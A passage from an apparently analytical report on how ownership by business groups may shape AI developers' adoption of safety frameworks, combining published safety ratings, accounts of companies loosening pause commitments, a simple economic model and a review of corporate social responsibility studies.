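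That last result partly measures openness. The institute relies mostly on public information but also sends companies a survey. Of the nine companies, only the five top-ranked ones answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit. Alibaba Cloud did not answer, so its score may understate what it does.

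The index is also not fully independent of the SaferAI study. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it prepared the material on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Both assessments cover five of the same companies and rank them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement would be more reassuring if the two had gathered all their evidence separately.

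The index has a more basic gap on ownership. It examines whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and its entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe their unusual arrangements at length. The entry for Alibaba Cloud describes it only as a for-profit company. That entry gave the reviewers no information about who controls the parent, or how the parent and its other businesses would share the cost of a delay.

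### Comparing developers under different owners

The table sets the SaferAI marks beside the index. A dash means that the assessment did not cover the company.

| Developer | Ownership | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Safety index (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stand-alone | 34% | 49% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone | 33% | 35% | 2.28 |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi group | 24% | 38% | – |
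| Meta | Large technology company | 21% | 15% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 20% | 12% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Large technology company | 18% | 25% | – |
| Amazon | Large technology company | 18% | 21% | – |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | 16% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | Large technology company | 16% | 23% | – |
| Magic | Stand-alone | 11% | 10% | – |
| Naver | Naver group (doubtful case) | 10% | 18% | – |
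| Cohere | Stand-alone | 8% | 7% | – |
| Z.ai | Stand-alone | – | – | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba (doubtful case) | – | – | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Stand-alone | – | – | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Stand-alone | – | – | 0.33 |

Comparing Alibaba Cloud with Z.ai is a better test of whether ownership matters than comparing it with Anthropic, which also differs in nationality, regulation and research history. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are both Chinese and release powerful models with open weights, and neither has published a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a diversified group and Z.ai is a start-up, yet their scores are 0.87 and 0.88.

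This suggests that being inside a larger company made little difference to Alibaba Cloud's safety practice. But the near-tie could easily be an accident. DeepSeek, another Chinese start-up outside any large group, scored 0.47, so the two start-ups differ from each other far more than Z.ai differs from Alibaba. If Alibaba were compared with DeepSeek instead, its ownership would look like an advantage. The reviewers mention that Alibaba's own security team works on safety alongside the team that builds its Qwen models, which is one possible benefit of a large parent.

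The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation. Chinese law requires developers to register algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content, and it allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, but no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks. Consistent with this, each company got a C- for current harms, which includes watermarking, privacy and performance on safety tests, and an F for assessing dangerous capabilities. Both seem to have done what the state required and little more, though DeepSeek got only a D- for current harms under the same laws.

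Comparing Z.ai and Alibaba also provides a small test of the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed them and Alibaba did not, although both signed the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024. Both received a D- for safety frameworks. One reviewer said the commitments signed by companies without a framework were generic. Z.ai and Alibaba were graded above DeepSeek and Mistral because they received slight credit for having dedicated safety teams.

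Google DeepMind and xAI both belong to American companies with several businesses and powerful founders, but Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and xAI 0.65. That gap is twice as large as the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If ownership by a larger company largely determined safety practice, their scores should have been closer.

The timing weakens this comparison, however. SpaceX confirmed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, only four months before the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. xAI's framework predates the purchase, since it dates from August 2025. So does xAI's decision in 2024 to give up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to a public purpose. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions of the index and failed to answer the survey for the first time. The purchase may have contributed, but xAI's poor record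 began when it was a stand-alone developer. A later edition will be a better test of SpaceX's influence.

Google DeepMind's result shows one way a parent company can blur responsibility. An earlier version of its framework named three bodies that would review its plans when a model reached a threshold, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. The version that SaferAI graded refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company scored 12% for governance, below Naver. An outsider can no longer tell from the document whether the AI unit or its parent would decide to stop a release. The index's reviewers also see a gap between the concern about risk that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expresses in public and Google's political conduct. The head of an AI unit may want stricter rules while the parent lobbies against them. A unit of an Asian group could be in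 the same position, with an owner who is harder to identify.

Naver is best compared with Magic and Cohere, which are also smaller developers that published a framework after signing the Seoul commitments. Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. All three frameworks are thin, and the companies' size or distance from the frontier would explain that regardless of who owns them.

Scores vary widely among stand-alone developers, which is the best reason not to expect much from comparing such pairs. Anthropic, at the top of the index, and Mistral, at the bottom, are both stand-alone companies. Any effect of ownership would have to be very large to show up against differences of that size, and the index includes only one company that resembles an Asian group.

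### How Western companies weakened their pledges

The standard has also changed. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This promise did not depend on what competitors did.

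Anthropic (2026) dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

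Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the second list is more demanding. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which graded a slightly later version, says Anthropic can justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and an independent trust that helps choose the directors must both approve. The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and keeps an earlier promise that outsiders will check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

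The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The changes vary in form:

- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. It must acknowledge this publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the others'.
- Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 under which it can justify a release by the small amount of risk the model adds to what competitors have already released. The reviewers judged that it had in effect cancelled its earlier commitment to pause.
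- In the version of Meta's framework that SaferAI marked, a critical threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Once a rival had released a similar model, Meta's would no longer meet that description.

xAI changed its text without a competitor clause. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards, and the final version in August said only that the company "may" give outside testers certain documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

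Weakening a written commitment does not necessarily weaken a company's safety practices, and some of the original promises may have been unworkable. SaferAI's researchers credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is also serious, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

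By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and Hassabis had said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Chinese developers, probably including Alibaba, would have to agree to such a pause.

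### What a late adopter would copy

A group writing its first safety framework today would have several templates to choose from. METR's list of elements that published frameworks share still includes conditions for halting development until safeguards are ready. The Seoul commitments still require a signatory to hold back a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough. A group that signed them and intended to comply would be promising more on this point than Anthropic, which pioneered such frameworks, does in its current policy.

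A late adopter is more likely to imitate the leading companies' latest policies, which would suit it very well. A clause that measures risk against competitors' models restricts a frontier developer only when nobody else has released anything as capable. For a developer that trails the leaders, it removes almost every restriction. Samsung or Naver could nearly always point to a stronger American or Chinese model and conclude that its own adds little danger. It could then publish a framework that closely resembles the Western ones without ever having to delay a product.

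This makes frameworks easier to publish and may well help them spread to more groups. It also makes a new framework weaker evidence of a company's intentions than one was in 2024, when a typical framework included a promise to stop.

A company that adopted the best provisions from all twelve frameworks could score 54% on SaferAI's assessment. In governance it could score 75%, by combining provisions such as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, OpenAI's safety advisory group and G42's risk committee. It would find much less to borrow on the technical side. No framework commits its company to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, and most companies describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they have. A business group that copied the best provisions would therefore have good committees but few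 proven methods for them to apply.

GovAI points out that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, alongside its voluntary policy. A late adopter in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could copy the wording of these documents, but it would face no fine for ignoring them unless it came under one of these laws or a similar one at home.

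## What economic theory predicts for a group-owned developer

The controlling owner of a business group must weigh what a safety framework costs the AI firm against its effects on the group's other companies, and owns a different share of the AI firm than of those companies. A simple model can show when such an owner would adopt a framework that a stand-alone developer would reject, and when the reverse is true. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

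### The owner's decision

A stand-alone developer that adopts a framework gains a benefit *B*, such as customers' trust, easier recruitment or fewer accidents. It also bears a cost *C*, which covers staff, computing power and the income it loses while a model waits for tests. Both compare adopting with staying out, so if customers would punish a firm for staying out, escaping that punishment is part of *B*. The firm adopts if:

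B − C > 0

Money spent on safety costs more when a firm is short of cash. If each dollar would bring the firm an extra *k* in some other use today, such as avoiding an expensive loan, then the condition becomes:

B − (1 + k)C > 0

The owner of a business group receives only a fraction *a* of the AI firm's profits and losses (the owner's cash-flow rights), so the owner's share of the result is *a*(*B* − (1 + *k*)*C*). Multiplying by *a* makes the result smaller but cannot turn a gain into a loss. A small stake alone therefore does not give the owner a reason to reject a framework that would pay for itself.

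The decision changes because the owner also has stakes in the AI firm's sister companies. These companies may gain *R* from a better reputation or better relations with regulators. They may also lose *D* if the AI products they were waiting for arrive late. If the owner's average cash-flow rights in these companies are *g*, the owner adopts the framework if:

a(B − (1 + k)C) + g(R − D) > 0

The owner in this model cares only about money, but real owners sometimes have other motives. Khanna and Yafeh recount that an Indian family's group bought Union Carbide India in 1994, apparently because the parents thought their son was spending too much time with their three hundred horses. An owner who fears advanced AI, or is very eager to build it, could also act on motives outside the model.

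### A worked example

Suppose the owner has 20% of the cash-flow rights in the AI firm and 35% in the rest of the group. The framework would bring the AI firm $60 million but cost it $100 million, and it would bring the sister companies $90 million. Nobody is short of cash, and no sister company suffers from a delay.

Stand-alone firm: 60 − 100 = −40

Group owner: 0.20 × (60 − 100) + 0.35 × 90 = −8 + 31.5 = 23.5

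The stand-alone firm declines and the group owner adopts. The table shows how the owner's result changes under other assumptions.

| Case | AI firm | Sister companies | Owner's share | Does it pay the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −40 | +90 | +23.5 | Yes |
| Delay costs sister companies 150 | −40 | −60 | −29 | No |
| Severe cash shortage (*k* = 1.5) | −190 | +90 | −6.5 | No |
| Symbolic version costing 10, undetected | +50 | +90 | +41.5 | Yes |
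| Symbolic version costing 10, detected and earning nothing | −10 | 0 | −2 | No |

In the starting case, the owner stops adopting once *k* exceeds 1.175, when a dollar today is worth more than $2.17 to the firm. Few healthy companies are that short of money. But if the sister companies gained only 40 instead of 90, the limit on *k* would fall to 0.3, and a much milder shortage would stop adoption.

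Delay is a more likely obstacle. With *k* at zero, adoption becomes unprofitable once delay costs the sister companies more than about 67. An AI affiliate that supplies its group's phones, appliances and call centres has secure customers, but the owner loses money in all of those businesses when a model is late.

An owner may even reject a framework that would pay for the AI firm. If *B* were 120, a stand-alone firm would gain 20 and adopt. With a delay that costs sister companies 150, the group owner would lose 17 and refuse:

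0.20 × (120 − 100) + 0.35 × (90 − 150) = 4 − 21 = −17

The control–ownership gap can therefore make adoption more or less likely. In this example, a dollar gained or lost by a sister company matters 1.75 times as much to the owner as a dollar gained or lost by the AI firm (0.35 / 0.20). A smaller stake in the AI firm makes adoption more likely if the framework helps the sister companies overall, and less likely if it harms them. This matters less at Samsung Electronics, where the same company does the AI work and makes the phones, so the owner has the same stake in both.

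### A shared name and shared regulators

The reputational part of *R* exists because outsiders cannot observe each company well. In Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, people see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behaviour. New members can suffer for what earlier members did, even long after those members have left. An AI affiliate could therefore improve its sister companies' reputations by being careful or harm them by being careless.

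A shared brand strengthens the connection. As *A Model of Brand Architecture Choice* explains, customers can pool what they know about a company's products across markets. How widely a company should use one brand depends on how closely those markets are related. Buyers of a group's phones may well care how safe its AI is, but buyers of its cement or petrol probably will not, so a very diversified group does not necessarily have a larger *R*.

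A scandal at one company in a group also damages its affiliates. *Contredanse*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, gives Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example and notes that affiliates cannot easily distance themselves from one another. It advises affiliates to respond differently from the company at fault, for example by emphasising social responsibility if that company makes technical repairs. If a group followed this advice after an AI accident, its affiliates might do a lot of charitable work while only the company at fault made technical repairs.

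Regulators can benefit sister companies even if public opinion doesn't change. A group that needs telephone licences, building permits and government contracts has more to gain from pleasing officials than a stand-alone laboratory. Even an informal reward can be valuable. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined its voluntary 33/50 pollution programme. Yet research cited in *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) found that inspections of participants fell by 6.6%, while inspections of non-participants rose by 8%.

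A government that wants a national AI champion may reward a group for joining a pledge at a summit it hosts, but still dislike the delay if the group holds back its best model to honour that pledge. *R* would then be positive for signing and negative for implementing.

### Cash from the rest of the group

The extra value of cash, *k*, depends on how groups finance their members. Almeida and Wolfenzon (2006) argue in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* that families build pyramids partly to use other shareholders' money. A family that owns half of a company with 100 in cash can put only its own 50 into a new firm it holds directly. If the company founds the new firm instead, the family can use all 100.

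The family also shares the new firm's losses with the company's other shareholders. The working version of the paper, Almeida and Wolfenzon (2005), contains the algebra, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the new firm needs 100 and will earn 120, but the family will divert 30% of those earnings to itself. Shareholders will then get back only 84. Counting its half of the existing company's cash, the family ends up with:

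Direct ownership: 50 + (120 − 100) = 70

Pyramid: 50 + (120 − 100) + 50% × (100 − 84) = 78

The additional 8 comes from the existing company's minority shareholders, who bear half of the shareholders' loss of 16. The model implies that firms that need a lot of investment and return little of it to outside investors tend to end up in pyramids. An AI developer with years of spending ahead could easily be one of these firms.

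A group with plenty of cash can therefore pay for testing that a start-up could not afford, which keeps *k* low. But it can also spend that cash on larger models. In an extension of their model, Almeida and Wolfenzon find that a family with a lot of retained earnings may invest too much in pyramid firms, because other shareholders bear part of the cost. Having a rich parent therefore does not guarantee that a developer's safety budget will grow as fast as its models.

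A cash shortage at one affiliate also affects the others. If the group has to rescue a shipyard or a chemical plant, *k* can rise at an AI firm whose own finances are sound. This risk may be especially large in China. *State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021) reports that group firms there rely much more on capital from fellow members than on outside markets.

Groups can also make it harder for other firms to raise money. *Should Business Groups Be Dismantled?* (Almeida and Wolfenzon 2004) argues that conglomerates may keep scarce capital for their own mediocre projects when other firms have better ones, and that this is particularly costly in countries with moderately developed financial markets. A stand-alone AI developer in such a country might cut its safety work because a nearby group has absorbed the available capital, which would make the group look more responsible by comparison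 than it is.

### Who pays for safety

In tunnelling, a controlling owner shifts value from affiliates where its cash-flow rights are low to affiliates where they are high. A safety framework can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. In the starting case, the AI firm loses 40 and its other shareholders bear 32 of that loss, while the benefits go to companies in which the owner has a larger stake.

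The owner would also prefer the AI firm to pay the bill. If the sister companies paid the 100 instead, the owner's gain would fall from 23.5 to 8.5:

0.20 × 60 + 0.35 × (90 − 100) = 12 − 3.5 = 8.5

An owner could go further and have the AI firm buy its testing from a sister company at an inflated price. If 30 of the 100 were profit for the sister company, the owner's gain would rise to 34. The AI firm would report a safety budget of 100, but 30 of it would buy no safety work. In a group with a lot of internal trade, safety budgets are therefore weak evidence that the AI firm is implementing its safety commitments.

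Tunnelling could lead the AI firm to adopt commitments that shareholders as a whole would reject. If *R* were only 30, the group's shareholders would together lose 10, but the owner would still gain 2.5. The public might benefit from the added safety, but the AI firm's outside investors would have good reason to object.

It is unclear how common tunnelling is. Khanna and Yafeh describe research on South Korean groups which found that when one affiliate took over another, the buyer rarely gained value but other group members did. This fits tunnelling, but it also fits mutual insurance, in which healthy affiliates rescue weak ones and expect the same in return. In India, profits at firms low in a pyramid respond less to changes in their industry than profits at firms higher up. Owners may be taking the extra profits in good years, but that does not readily explain why profits at these firms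 also fall less in bad years.

Khanna and Yafeh also ask why outsiders keep buying shares in groups if they expect owners to exploit them. They find it implausible that investors are naive, and think a group's reputation for treating small shareholders fairly is a better explanation. An owner who wants to raise more money for AI would have to protect that reputation, which limits how much of the safety costs the owner can shift to other shareholders.

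### Pledges as clubs

Economists and political scientists often analyse voluntary programmes as clubs. Members meet the club's standards and in return benefit from its good reputation, which outsiders cannot use. Meeting the standards is the main expense for most members. Potoski and Prakash report in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that setting up and auditing an environmental management system under ISO 14001, an international standard, could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

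A club is useful when customers cannot check a firm's conduct. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models an industry in which cleaner production costs more and buyers cannot see who uses it. Without a credible certificate, no firm produces cleanly, because none can charge extra for it. AI safety has the same problem, since few customers can tell whether a developer tested its model properly.

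The good name depends on standards for what members must do and on rules for monitoring and enforcing those standards, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Swords can be outside audits, public disclosure or penalties. The Seoul commitments rely mostly on disclosure and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

Whether members keep to the rules after joining probably depends on monitoring, as Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, point out. The worked example shows how. Suppose outsiders detect a symbolic framework with probability *p*. The owner's expected gain from it is:

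41.5 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 41.5 − 43.5p

The owner gains 23.5 from implementing the framework, assuming that outsiders recognise it as genuine. The symbolic version is therefore more profitable if the chance of detection is below about 41%. If the group is moderately short of cash (*k* = 0.5), that threshold rises to 62%, because the symbolic version saves money that the group needs elsewhere.

A group with a valuable name may still have less incentive to pretend than a stand-alone firm. If *B* were 120, a stand-alone firm would do better by pretending unless the chance of detection exceeded 75%. A group owner would do better by implementing once the chance exceeded 32%, because its sister companies would also lose their benefit if the pretence were detected. Between those two figures, only the group would implement. *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (2004) similarly finds that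 a shared brand can lead a company with two products to raise quality when the chance of detection is in a middle range.

That conclusion depends on outsiders punishing the whole group. *Umbrella branding with imperfect observability and moral hazard* (Cabral, 2009) shows that a shared brand can make the punishment for a failure harsher or milder. It may also be harder for outsiders to notice when a group falls short. *CSR decoupling within business groups and the risk of perceived greenwashing* (Bothello, Ioannou and colleagues, 2023) argues that a group's parent company can report its affiliates' good deeds as part of its own identity, and finds that investors partly excuse the parent for doing less itself. A parent could advertise one affiliate's careful testing while another affiliate released models with very little testing.

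Potoski and Prakash note that some firms break their commitments because they lack the knowledge or staff to comply, rather than by choice. Audits would reveal this problem but not solve it, and a group that has never tested a frontier model may need training more than penalties.

The value of membership can also change after a company joins, because a club's organisers may weaken its standards once it has a good reputation. Outsiders who expect this will hold back their rewards. Several leading AI companies have already loosened their promises, so a group that joins now may earn less goodwill than the first members did. Some stakeholders don't reward members and only penalise firms that stay out, which gives a group a reason to sign but little reason to do more than the minimum.

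Governments could make membership more attractive by offering lighter regulation, but this has not reliably attracted many members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that American environmental programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute to the programmes' design. If a government offered valuable privileges to signatories of an AI pledge, it would probably ask for more in return, raising *C* as well as *R*.

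### Two theories of business groups

The two rival theories of business groups make different predictions about these terms. If groups make up for missing institutions, a group with a trusted name has a lot to lose from a dangerous product and can use its internal capital market to pay for preventing one. This theory predicts that such a group will implement its framework, especially where outside institutions are weak.

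If groups mainly extract value for their owners, *R* consists largely of favours from officials, and signing a commitment may be enough to obtain them. The owner would spend as little as possible on implementation, charge that spending to affiliates owned mostly by other people, and protect sister companies from delays. Weak institutions would make implementation less likely, because nobody would catch an owner who only pretended to comply.

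Both theories are compatible with early signing, so lists of signatories cannot show which is right. Evidence from inside companies would be more useful, particularly on who paid for safety work and whether anyone ever delayed a product that a sister company wanted. Both theories could also apply to the same group if it protects its reputation in consumer markets and exploits its political ties elsewhere.

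### Testable predictions

The model and the theories behind it lead to the following predictions, all for developers with similar size and technical ability.

For signing:

- Groups that depend heavily on licences and government contracts sign sooner than stand-alone developers when their home government supports a pledge. They have no such lead when officials are indifferent.
- A shortage of cash has little effect on signing, because a signature costs almost nothing.
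- AI affiliates that use the group's name sign more often than affiliates with a separate brand.

For publishing:

- Groups publish frameworks more often when foreign customers, investors or regulators ask for them.
- Where nobody outside checks compliance, groups publish frameworks with detailed committees and procedures but few limits that could stop a release.

For implementing:

- Safety spending falls when the group as a whole runs short of cash, even if the AI affiliate is profitable, and the published framework stays the same.
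- Groups delay models less often when sister companies need them for their own products.
- A wider control–ownership gap increases implementation when safety work benefits the sister companies overall, and reduces it when delays harm them.
- Outside audits increase implementation most in groups whose affiliates share a valuable name.

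## Do group firms take on more voluntary responsibilities? The statistical studies

Most statistical studies find that affiliates of business groups take on somewhat more social responsibility than similar independent firms. They mainly spend more on charity and score higher on broad ratings of social responsibility. The evidence is weaker, and sometimes negative, for disclosure and for restraint that costs a firm money, which is mostly what an AI safety framework involves.

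These studies concern corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning spending, conduct and disclosure for social or environmental ends. There are too few group-owned AI developers for a similar study of AI safety. Most of the researchers used regressions, which compare group firms with other firms after adjusting for differences such as size, debt and industry. These regressions cannot prove that joining a group changes how a firm behaves, because the founders who built large groups may differ from other founders in ways nobody measured.

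### South Korean affiliates and independent firms

*Business Groups and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2018) used scores from ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database that rates each company relative to the others it covers. South Korean affiliates scored higher than independent firms overall and on the social and environmental parts of the score.

CSR also seemed to reduce the harm that bad news did to affiliates. The researchers think groups have a particular reason to want this protection, because scandals spread from one affiliate to the others. A group could value an AI safety framework for the same reason, even if no customer had asked for one.

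*CSR activities and internal capital markets* (Choi, Han and Kwon, 2019) also found that chaebol affiliates scored better on average, and it gives two reasons. Some chaebol have a corporate foundation that acts as a CSR headquarters and directs money to where it does the most good. Donations by the whole group also appear to raise individual affiliates' scores.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a central safety team that serves several affiliates. It could share scarce expertise across the group at low cost. But a safety team is of limited use unless it can delay a product, whereas a foundation can give money away without interfering in any affiliate's business.

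*Group-affiliated Firms and Corporate Social Responsibility Activities* (Lee, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion. Affiliates scored 0.31 points lower than other firms on a 100-point index, after adjusting for size, debt, profit, growth, industry and other differences. The index comes from the Korea Economic Justice Institute (KEJI), a civic group that scores the top 200 listed companies. The sample had 749 observations from 2013 to 2016, each covering one firm in one year, and just over half were of affiliates.

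That is a small difference, about 15% of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). It also appears only after the adjustments. Before them, affiliates and other firms scored almost the same, and Lee's figures show why. Affiliates in the sample had roughly 2.6 times the assets of other firms, a difference of 0.95 on the logarithmic scale that Lee used, and each unit on that scale was worth 0.314 points:

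Effect of larger size: 0.95 × 0.314 ≈ +0.30 points

Effect of belonging to a group: −0.31 points

The two effects cancel out, so an affiliate does about as well as the average listed firm but slightly worse than an independent firm of its own size. The comparison with the average firm may be more useful to a government deciding whether to worry about the chaebol, because large size and group ownership go together in these groups.

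Lee also matched affiliates with independent firms that had similar finances, which widened the difference to 0.64 points. But only 99 of about 390 affiliate observations had a match. The largest chaebol companies probably dropped out, because few independent Korean firms are anywhere near their size. The matched result is therefore weak evidence about a company like Samsung Electronics. Lee also acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether matching corrects for unmeasured differences between firms.

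Lee may disagree with Choi, Han and Kwon because the studies define a group differently. Lee took the Fair Trade Commission's list of large groups and added smaller ones from a commercial database. Small groups are less likely to have a foundation, and foundations were one of the main sources of the advantage that Choi, Han and Kwon found. The choice of index cannot explain the disagreement, because the 2018 conference version of Choi, Han and Kwon's paper also names the KEJI index.

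More recently, Lee, Shin and Lee (2023), in *Business group affiliation and corporate sustainability performance in emerging economies*, also found that group affiliates performed better than other firms. They argue that the public expects more from Korean affiliates because of the part that groups played in the country's development. The advantage was smaller for affiliates at the centre of their group and for those with more foreign shareholders. Samsung Electronics is central to its group, so it may face less of this pressure than a minor affiliate would. The result for foreign shareholders is some evidence against the prediction that foreign investors will push groups to publish safety frameworks, but it concerns only the difference between affiliates and other firms, and foreign investors could still raise standards at both.

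### The family's stake and the control–ownership gap

Korean studies agree more about the effect of family control, which is mostly negative. Choi, Han and Kwon found lower CSR where families had more control, even though chaebol affiliates did better on average. Choi, Jo and colleagues found lower CSR where there was a wider gap between the owner's share of the votes and share of the profits (cash-flow rights). They cite official figures showing that controlling shareholders of Korean groups averaged 48.7% of the votes but 17.9% of the cash-flow rights from 2004 to 2010. *The Control-Ownership Wedge and Corporate Social Responsibility*, another study of chaebol, also found that CSR fell as the gap widened.

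Choi, Jo and colleagues read this as a sign that owners with a wide gap enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense.

*Trees in the Forest* (Oh, Ree and colleagues, 2023) complicates this explanation. The study compared affiliates of Korean groups and found less CSR where the family owned a larger share. Its explanation is that a family wants both a good name and high profits, so it places CSR in affiliates where other shareholders pay most of the cost. The pattern was stronger in groups with more charitable foundations and in groups with larger and more varied business networks.

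At first sight this contradicts the studies of the control–ownership gap, because a larger family stake should narrow the gap and so raise CSR. But both can be true if votes and stakes rise together. Suppose a family has the following rights in two affiliates:

| | Votes | Cash-flow rights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate A | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Affiliate B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Both findings predict more CSR at affiliate A, where the family owns less and the gap is narrower. They conflict only when the family has the same share of votes in both affiliates. If it has 50% of the votes in each, but 10% of the cash flow in one and 40% in the other, the gap studies predict more CSR at the affiliate with 40%, while *Trees in the Forest* predicts more at the one with 10%.

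The findings conflict for SK. Its owner family's small direct stake would favour CSR, but the wide gap between control and ownership that usually comes with such a stake would not.

The simple model of a group owner's decision allows either result, and the statistics do not yet show which effect would be stronger for AI safety.

A better board does not necessarily solve the problem. *Board Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Oh, Chang and Jung, 2019) found that Korean boards with outside directors who owned shares and directors with varied educational backgrounds were associated with more CSR in firms run by professional managers, but less in firms run by the owning family. The same risk committee could therefore work well at one developer and poorly at another, even though both would get the same governance score in an assessment of their safety frameworks.

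### India, China and international comparisons

The Indian evidence favours groups, but much of it concerns charity. Sahasranamam, Arya and Sud (2019), in *Ownership structure and corporate social responsibility in an emerging market*, studied listed firms with annual sales above 5 billion rupees from 2008 to 2015. They measured each firm's combined donations and community spending as a share of its sales. Donations included gifts to religious causes and disaster relief, and community spending included parks, roads and temples.

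Affiliates spent more than independent firms after adjustments for size, age, debt, spare cash, past profit, industry and year. The coefficient was 0.152 when group membership was the only ownership measure in the regression, and 0.240 when the researchers also included family and government ownership. If their logarithmic scale used natural logarithms, the larger coefficient means affiliates spent about 27% more. Spending also rose with the family's stake, but this effect was no stronger inside groups. The researchers suggest that a family may have to run the affiliate as well as own it for its stake to have a stronger effect there.

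The sums are small. Average spending was 0.06% of sales, which is about 3 million rupees a year for a firm with sales of 5 billion rupees. Spending 27% more would add about 800,000 rupees.

The results also depend heavily on the controls. Without them, affiliates and independent firms spent about the same share of sales, and family firms spent less than other firms. Government-owned firms spent over six times as much as private ones on average, but government ownership had a weakly negative coefficient in the full regression.

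Indian law began requiring large companies to spend 2% of their profits on CSR in April 2014, late in the study period. Sahasranamam and colleagues still treat the spending as voluntary, because firms faced no penalty for falling short until 2017.

Ray and Ray Chaudhuri (2018) looked beyond charity in a survey of 163 listed Indian firms, 76 of them group affiliates. Affiliates reported adopting more environmental and social strategies than independent firms. The number they adopted also depended less on their own spare resources, probably because they could draw on the group's. This supports the idea that a rich group can pay for safety work that an AI affiliate could not afford alone. But the answers came from the firms' own senior executives, and those in a group with a famous name may be especially keen to describe it as responsible.

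China's state-owned group firms seem less likely to take on voluntary responsibilities. Guo, He and Zhong (2018), in *Business groups and corporate social responsibility*, found weaker CSR in these firms. They suggest that such firms have less need to earn the approval of the government and the public because they already have it. G42 has published a safety framework, although the same argument could apply to it because it has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers. It may have done so because it also needs the approval of foreign governments and customers.

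Krammer, Porumb and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Beacons not burdens*. They studied 4,368 firms in 43 countries from 2003 to 2016 and matched group affiliates with similar independent firms. Affiliates had better social performance, and their advantage was greater in countries with strong institutions and smaller in groups that were more diversified or more hierarchical.

Krammer and colleagues found that group firms' advantage is larger where institutions are stronger, the opposite of what we would expect if groups mainly made up for weak institutions. Groups may behave well partly because outsiders can notice when they do not. The finding gives more reason for optimism about South Korea than about countries with weaker institutions. But Samsung, Reliance and SK are highly diversified, so the average advantage across all affiliates probably overstates theirs.

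### Disclosure and action

Publishing a safety framework is voluntary disclosure, and family owners are often reluctant to disclose. Among affiliates of Korean groups, voluntary disclosure of environmental performance has a U-shaped relationship with the family's stake. As the stake rises from zero to 10%, the chance that the firm discloses falls by about 17 percentage points. It keeps falling until the stake reaches about 60%, then recovers. As the stake rises from 90% to 100%, the chance of disclosure rises by 17 points, to about 50%. The curve is steeper when a family member is chief executive.

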